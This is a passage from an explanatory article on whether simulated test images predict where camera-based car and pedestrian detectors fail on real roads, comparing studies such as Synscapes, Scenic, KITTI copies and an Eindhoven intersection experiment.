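The same verdict can also have different causes in simulation and on the track. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings of the six unsafe runs and attributed four to planning and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. Only one was a perception failure, in which the system failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. A tester who rebuilds a scene to check a detector should therefore record the detector's boxes in both versions, because the vehicle's behaviour alone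 can't show whether the same error recurred.

Checking only a camera detector is easier because nobody has to drive. The tester can park a van and a hatchback on a closed road, measure their positions and photograph them from the right spot. Moving the camera a few centimetres between photographs would show whether the detector misses the car consistently or only from one exact position.

### Making the rendered image look more real

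The easiest check is to make the rendered image more realistic and run the detector again. Sorokin and Friedl did this with neural style transfer, which gives one picture the colours and textures of another. They report that it raised agreement with the real vehicle by 2.6 per cent, which is about 17 of the 636 answers they compared if they mean percentage points. They suggest that the transfer helped by making objects that are hard to see in reality also hard to see in the rendered image. A standard measure of the difference between two sets of images fell only from 159.5 to 151.9, so the restyled images were still far from photographs.

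If a failure disappears after restyling, it depended on something the restyling changed. That may have been an unrealistic surface, but the new image may also have a clearer outline or a slightly different car. If the failure remains, the tester has ruled out the colours and textures that changed, but not the 3D model or the shadows, which are the same in both images.

Making a synthetic image more realistic doesn't guarantee the same result on a photograph. Cheng and colleagues prove that a synthetic image must give similar detections if its pixels differ from the real image's by less than the detector can tolerate. But detectors may tolerate very little, as YOLOv4's response to invisible noise showed. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the studies they reviewed try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, but warn that narrowing it doesn't establish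 that simulated and physical tests give the same result.

### When no real match exists

Simulators are most valuable for rare scenes, which are also the hardest to check against real images. None of the 700 images in the 2021 experiment showed a car cutting in from the right, even though this is ordinary in traffic. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a car standing sideways behind a van, a set of 700 has a 93 per cent chance of containing no example. The tester would need 300,000 labelled images to expect 30 examples.

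An empty search therefore shows only that the collection doesn't cover the scenario, not whether the failure is real. Kim and colleagues suggest using such gaps to decide what to record next. Simulation can also produce scenes that have no real counterpart at all. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) describes how to measure this from the ground truth alone, by calculating how many images in each set have a similar image in the other. If few synthetic images have a match, a comparison of the detector's results covers only a small part of the synthetic test.

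Re-rendering recorded drives doesn't solve the problem, because making a rare scene means changing a common one. Lindström and colleagues moved the camera sideways to imitate a car leaving its lane. Agreement fell quickly, even with detectors trained to tolerate flaws in rendered images.

| Sideways shift | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 71.3 | 77.4 |
| 1 metre | 42.6 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
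| 2 metres | 39.7 | 53.8 | 59.5 |

No real photographs exist from the shifted positions, so the researchers compared the new detections with those from the original position, after correcting for the shift. Part of the fall may be genuine, since a real car can disappear behind another when the camera moves. The rest comes from poorer rendering, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

The usual way around this is to measure agreement on common scenes and assume that it also holds for rare ones. Cheng and colleagues state this assumption but don't test it. The assumption is doubtful for scenes that show parts of a car the renderer seldom draws. A simulator may agree well with photographs of upright cars and still draw the underside of an overturned car badly. Neural rendering has a similar limit, because it can't learn the far side of a parked car from a recording that shows only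 the near side.

If no photograph matches the synthetic scene exactly, a tester can look for photographs that share part of it. For the hatchback at an angle behind a van, one search could find cars half hidden behind vans and another could find fully visible cars at the same angle. If the detector often misses the half-hidden cars, the synthetic failure becomes more believable. If it finds nearly all the cars in both groups, the failure may still be real, because the angle and the van might cause trouble only in combination. A tester could settle that in an afternoon by photographing two parked vehicles, but recreating an overturned lorry at night in the rain would require a proving ground and a lorry available to tip over.

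## Do synthetic test sets predict where detectors fail on real roads?

A synthetic test set can be useful even if few of its individual failures recur in photographs. An engineer choosing between two detectors, or deciding whether to improve detection in darkness or in rain, mainly needs the set to rank the options correctly. This table gives invented recall figures for three detectors on real roads and in two simulators.

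| Detector | Real roads | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 74% |
| B | 83% | 63% | 80% |
| C | 76% | 56% | 86% |

In Simulator 1, every score is 20 points too low, but the order is right. The engineer would correctly choose A and correctly conclude that it finds 14 more cars in every 100 than C does, but would be wrong to conclude that A misses 30 per cent of cars. If the requirement were a recall of 80 per cent, all three detectors would fail in the simulator, although A and B meet it on the road.

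The average score in Simulator 2 is only 3 points below the real average, but the detectors rank in reverse order, so the engineer would choose the worst one. From these scores, the engineer can conclude only that detectors like these find roughly four cars in five. A tester who compared only the averages would pick the wrong simulator for choosing a detector.

The rows could also be driving conditions or kinds of error. In each case, a short list can match real results by luck. A simulator with no connection to reality would rank two detectors correctly half the time, three one time in six, and five one time in 120.

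### Unfamiliar pictures or a real weakness?

Wrenninge and Unger (2018), in *Synscapes*, asked whether a detector misses a car in a rendered image because of a real weakness or only because the image looks unfamiliar, and measured how large the effect of unfamiliarity can be. Each of their 25,000 street images shows a different scene. They computed the lighting with the physically based method that film studios use, and simulated light scattering in the lens and sensor noise.

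They ran a Faster R-CNN trained on KITTI on 1,000 of these images and on 1,000 from Grand Theft Auto V. The first column of results averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the other two use 0.5.

| Test images | Mean average precision | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (real) | 45.6% | 53.4% | 84.7% |
| Synscapes | 20.6% | 35.5% | 43.8% |
| Grand Theft Auto V | 6.1% | 2.1% | 9.6% |

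Someone who tested this detector only on the game images would conclude that it can hardly detect cars. Wrenninge and Unger think Synscapes did better mostly because it simulates the sensor more accurately and has more varied scenes.

Some of the drop from 45.6 to 20.6 per cent may have causes other than rendering. Synscapes imitates Cityscapes, a real collection that differs from KITTI in contrast and in the number of cars per image, so a detector trained on KITTI might also do worse on real Cityscapes photographs. Testing the detector on those photographs would have measured that part of the drop. After further training on Synscapes, the same network scored 57.0 per cent on the Synscapes test images, so the scenes themselves were not too hard.

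Wrenninge and Unger also compared FRRN and DeepLab, two networks trained on Cityscapes to assign a class to every pixel. DeepLab's average score over 19 classes was higher than FRRN's on the real images and on all three synthetic sets. The IoU results for cars alone were less consistent.

| Test images | FRRN | DeepLab |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (real) | 92.2% | 95.4% |
| Synscapes | 78.7% | 72.7% |
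| Grand Theft Auto V | 68.0% | 80.3% |
| Synthia, an older synthetic set | 27.7% | 51.8% |

The two networks' ranking on cars reverses only on Synscapes, the synthetic set where both scored highest overall. They are just 3 points apart on real cars, so a modest rendering effect is enough to swap them. A tester interested in cars should therefore check the ranking for cars, even when the overall ranking matches the one on real images.

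### Two detectors at one intersection

The most direct evidence on current detector designs comes from Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024), in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*. They tested a small and a large version of YOLOv8, both trained on photographs. One experiment used the five KITTI drives and their copies in Virtual KITTI 2. In the other, they used video from a fixed camera at an intersection in Eindhoven, which they rebuilt in a game engine.

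They labelled 60 real frames for each of four conditions and rendered 1,000 synthetic ones, scattering vehicles along the lanes instead of copying the recorded traffic. The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.25, so even badly placed boxes can count as correct.

| Condition | Small, real | Small, rendered | Large, real | Large, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 67% | 55% | 79% | 73% |
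| Rainy day | 65% | 54% | 79% | 72% |
| Dry night | 64% | 36% | 76% | 56% |
| Rainy night | 53% | 38% | 61% | 59% |

The large detector scored higher than the smaller one in all four conditions and on all five KITTI drives, in both real and rendered images. Ranking these two was easier than ranking two closely matched detectors would be, because they are different sizes of the same design and were 4 to 14 points apart on real images.

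The simulator also overstated the large detector's advantage. On rainy nights, its lead was 8 points in reality but 21 in simulation. An engineer deciding whether the larger network justifies a more expensive processor needs to know how big the gap is as well as which detector is better.

The order of difficulty differed between simulation and reality. In reality, darkness alone lowered each detector's score by 3 points, and rain at night lowered it by a further 11 to 15. In simulation, darkness alone lowered scores by 17 to 19 points, and adding rain raised them slightly. Rain by day had little effect in either. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest using simulation to identify difficult conditions and then collecting real images of them. Here, engineers following that advice would have collected images on dry nights, although the detectors did worse on real wet nights.

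The figures from real roads are also uncertain. Each comes from 60 frames of a single 15-minute video, so chance differences in traffic may explain part of the difference between the two nights. The score also gives trucks the same weight as cars, and in the simulation the detectors often missed trucks or labelled them as cars. Scoring only the cars brought the real and rendered results closer, but most of the differences remained statistically significant.

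Fokkinga and colleagues also report partial agreement between SHIFT and BDD100K, a collection of real driving images. Scores fell in similar ways on both datasets as conditions changed, but they were highest in clear weather on SHIFT and under overcast skies on BDD100K.

### How labels can change the ranking

The KITTI drives show that a ranking can change for reasons unrelated to the rendering. The next table gives the large detector's results. The share of missed vehicles is calculated from the published counts.

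| Drive | Average precision, real | Average precision, copy | Labelled vehicles, real | Labelled vehicles, copy | Missed, real | Missed, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street | 75% | 63% | 2,898 | 5,327 | 12% | 32% |
| City road and busy intersection | 50% | 50% | 1,226 | 1,417 | 33% | 33% |
| Busy intersection, camera stationary | 63% | 66% | 762 | 747 | 21% | 20% |
| Forest road | 86% | 88% | 1,413 | 1,413 | 8% | 6% |
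| Motorway | 65% | 60% | 6,404 | 8,535 | 21% | 33% |

The forest road is the easiest drive and the city road the hardest in both the real images and their synthetic copies. The stationary intersection moves from fourth place on the real images to second on the copies, also with the small detector. Eight of the ten pairs of drives keep their order. A random ranking would do at least that well about 12 per cent of the time, so this is only moderate evidence of agreement.

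The order may have changed because KITTI's annotators left out many hidden cars that the simulator labelled. On the three drives where the real footage and its simulated copy have similar numbers of labels, the detector's miss rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. On the crowded street, the copy has 84 per cent more labels, and the detector missed 32 per cent of the vehicles in it, compared with 12 per cent in the real footage.

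Fokkinga and colleagues removed boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high, but this left in large boxes around cars that were almost completely hidden. In an example they examined from the crowded street, most of the missed cars were so hidden that people could hardly see them either. Dropping the labels of cars with too small a visible fraction might well restore the order of the drives, but nobody has tested this on these results.

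The labels also affect which kind of error seems more common. On the real crowded street, the detector produced 3,028 phantom detections and missed 345 vehicles. On the copy, it produced 913 phantoms and missed 1,681 vehicles. Some of the real street's "phantoms" were good boxes around cars that no annotator had labelled. A developer would probably raise the confidence threshold to remove phantoms if they saw only the real counts, but lower it to recover missed cars if they saw only the copy's.

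At Eindhoven, the large detector's boxes were wrong more often in the real images by day, when bicycles and pedestrians crowd the background, but more often in the rendered images at night. Some mistakes appeared in both versions. For example, the detectors labelled vehicles in the top corners of the picture as aeroplanes in both, so a tester could have discovered this mistake from the simulation alone.

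Fokkinga and colleagues also tested whether the real and rendered scores were equal and usually found that they weren't. But with hundreds of frames, even a 2-point difference on the forest road was statistically significant. For choosing between two detectors, a more useful test would be whether the same one scores higher on both sets.

The researchers then looked for a way to check a simulated test set without labelled photographs. Detectors tend to be more confident about nearer vehicles, so the researchers compared how confidence changed with a box's height in the picture, which indicates distance, in real and rendered images. The patterns differed in most cases. One possible reason is that the camera in the KITTI copies appears to point slightly higher than the real one. The researchers concluded that nobody had yet found a way to validate a simulated test set without real data.

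### Day, night, fog and rain on a proving ground

A proving ground removes some of these problems because the tester also controls the real scene. In *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*, Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) built one scenario on a proving ground and reproduced it in two simulators, by day, at night, in fog and in rain. They ran a series-production detector on all the recordings and compared its scores. Using two simulators helps show whether a difference from reality is specific to one program or common to simulators more generally.

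In another study, Reway combined several perception measures into a single figure, G, for the gap between real and simulated drives. The tests covered camera and radar by day, at night and in rain, and produced more than two hours of data. G was mostly positive, which means that the system usually performed worse in the simulated drives than in the real ones. A simulator with this bias mainly predicts failures that do not happen in reality, but an average like G can still hide objects that the system misses only in reality.

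Reway also compared two ways of feeding in simulated data. One sends the data directly to the electronics, bypassing the sensing hardware. The other stimulates the sensor itself, for instance by showing a camera the simulated picture on a screen. The second method consistently gave the smaller gap. Reway concluded that daytime tests can justifiably be done in simulation, but that bad-weather tests still need better models or real drives.

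The Eindhoven results mostly fit this. The large detector's real and rendered scores differed by 6 to 7 points in daytime and 20 points on dry nights. On rainy nights they differed by only 2 points, but the small detector's differed by 15, so the large detector's close match is probably partly due to chance.

### Comparing only similar views

Real and rendered sets often contain different arrangements of objects, which can change the scores even if the rendering is perfect. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* deals with this by comparing only objects in similar surroundings. The objects were small red and green cones for a model vehicle, and the detector was a YOLOv5. The procedure has three steps:

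1. Cut out a patch of 120 by 120 pixels around each labelled cone.
2. Treat two cones as similar if the labelled areas in their patches have an IoU of at least 0.8.
3. For each cone, collect the similar real and simulated cones, and compare the IoU scores that the detector achieved on the two groups.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the scores in one group would have to change to match the other. If all the real boxes have an IoU of 0.5, while half the simulated boxes have 0.9 and half have 0.1, the means are equal, but the distance is 0.4 because it also reflects how the scores are spread.

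Comparing groups also makes the result less sensitive to small camera errors. The researchers rendered the same drive twice, with random errors of about a centimetre in the camera's position and a degree in its angle. The detector's scores on individual cones changed noticeably, while the group distributions changed less. Part of any difference between a photograph and its copy may therefore come from such errors rather than from a lack of realism.

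A detector trained on real images behaved almost identically in a laboratory and in a simulated copy of it, but one trained on simulated images behaved very differently in the two. The second detector also gave similar results in the simulated laboratory and a simulated hallway, but its results varied more between the real ones. Testing it only in simulation would have made it look much more consistent than it was.

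The good agreement for the first detector is encouraging, but in the Synscapes results, a detector trained on real images lost more than half its score. The cones are plain objects in a known room, and the first detector had trained on photographs of that room. Cars are harder to render convincingly because they come in many shapes and have reflective paint and glass.

When the researchers compared parts of the real laboratory set with parts of its synthetic copy, only about half of the cones had a similar partner. Even between two parts of the real set, the share was only about 60 per cent, and between different places it could fall below 20 per cent. The hallway cones without partners tended to be in more complicated arrangements. For cars, the equivalent would be dense traffic, where overlap causes many of the failures. Testers should therefore publish the share of matched objects along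 with the agreement, and shouldn't apply the result to unmatched objects.

### Why good training images can make a poor test

Johnson-Roberson and colleagues showed that detectors trained only on synthetic images from the game Grand Theft Auto V can work on real roads. *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a Faster R-CNN trained on at least 50,000 images from the game did better on KITTI than one trained on Cityscapes, a smaller dataset of real images.

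*SDQM* (2025) calls "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real" the established method for assessing synthetic data sets in computer vision. This method measures how useful the images are for training, not how well they predict failures.

A detector trained on synthetic images can then be tested on real ones, but the result of a synthetic test depends on the rendered images, so a flaw in them can cause a failure or hide one. If a simulator makes every night too dark, training on its images might still help a detector notice faint cars, but testing on them would exaggerate how often it misses cars at night. Conversely, 200 carefully rendered scenes might be enough to rank detectors well but far too few to train one.

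Wrenninge and Unger's results for cars show how different the two properties can be. They trained FRRN on each synthetic set and tested it on Cityscapes, then did the reverse.

| Synthetic set | Trained on it, tested on real cars | Trained on real images, tested on its cars |
|---|---|---|
| Synthia | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Grand Theft Auto V | 27.4% | 68.0% |

Synthia was the better training set for this network, but the network's test score on the game images was much closer to its 92.2 per cent on real cars. For DeepLab, the two sets were almost equally good for training, at 75.9 and 78.6 per cent, but its test scores on them were 28 points apart. A closer score doesn't make the game images a valid test, because a network could make different errors on them than on real images.

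Testing on the same kind of images used for training can be especially misleading. In *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026), a detector for assembly parts trained only on synthetic images had a recall of 98.5 per cent on synthetic test images and 75.5 per cent on real ones. Precision hardly fell, and the researchers describe the transfer as successful, but the detector missed about one part in four in the real images, compared with about one in 70 in the synthetic ones.

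Mixing in some real images doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Tan, B N and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor*, trained seven detectors for event cameras on different mixtures of real and simulated recordings. The detector trained on the most real data had the lowest score, 12.2 per cent, on a validation set that was nearly half simulated, but the highest, 15.7 per cent, on the real test recordings. A developer choosing by validation score would have rejected the detector that did best on real recordings. Each mixture had only one training run, so luck may have contributed.

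The same issue limits the main experiments with Scenic, because Fremont and colleagues both trained and tested SqueezeDet on images from Grand Theft Auto V. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues' results make it plausible that a detector trained on the game's images would work on photographs, but they don't show that a detector trained on photographs would miss the same overlapping cars or draw the same extra boxes around close ones.

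A detector trained on images from the game may behave differently from one trained on photographs. Ljungqvist and colleagues trained one YOLOv3 on game images and another on real driving images, then compared the outputs of each layer when both networks received the same pictures. The early layers, which respond to simple features, were the most alike, and the final part, which produces the boxes and scores, differed most. Networks with different internal outputs can still produce the same detections, so the direct test would be to run a detector trained on photographs on the original Scenic scenes, with easy scenes from the game as a control.

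### From a visual difference to a changed verdict

A rendered car that looks wrong affects a test's outcome only if it changes the detector's output, that output changes how the tested vehicle drives, and the driving changes the verdict from pass to fail or the reverse. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that each of these steps needs its own evidence. Better images may not change the vehicle's behaviour, while a small timing error can change the verdict if the vehicle is close to a braking threshold.

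At 50 kilometres an hour and 25 frames a second, a rendering flaw that delays detection by two frames delays braking by about 1.1 metres. The vehicle still passes the test if it would otherwise have stopped 10 metres short of the car ahead, but it hits the car if it would have stopped only half a metre short.

Most research covers only part of this chain. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measures in the 235 studies they reviewed into four families: sensor or perception results, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used measures from at least two families, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Even a study that measures several things may not show that one caused another, and Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies had traced a visual discrepancy to a changed verdict.

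Repeating the older comparisons with new detectors is also difficult, because 188 of the 235 studies reported no public code, data or other material. Among all the studies, 132 compared simulation directly with reality or with a matched real test. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a small-scale vehicle to compare full simulation, two setups that mix real and virtual parts, and fully real tests. Replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages can help show where results begin to diverge.

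The 2026 review recommends shared collections of paired simulated and real tests that report all four combinations of pass and fail, and that separate routine scenes from those near the pass mark. Developers could then see how often each simulator causes false alarms and how often it causes false confidence. Where false confidence is more dangerous, they could set a stricter pass mark in simulation. For example, if vehicles must stop at least 1 metre short of an obstacle on the road, developers might require 2 metres in simulation. This would catch some failures that simulation would otherwise miss, but it would also produce more false alarms to investigate.
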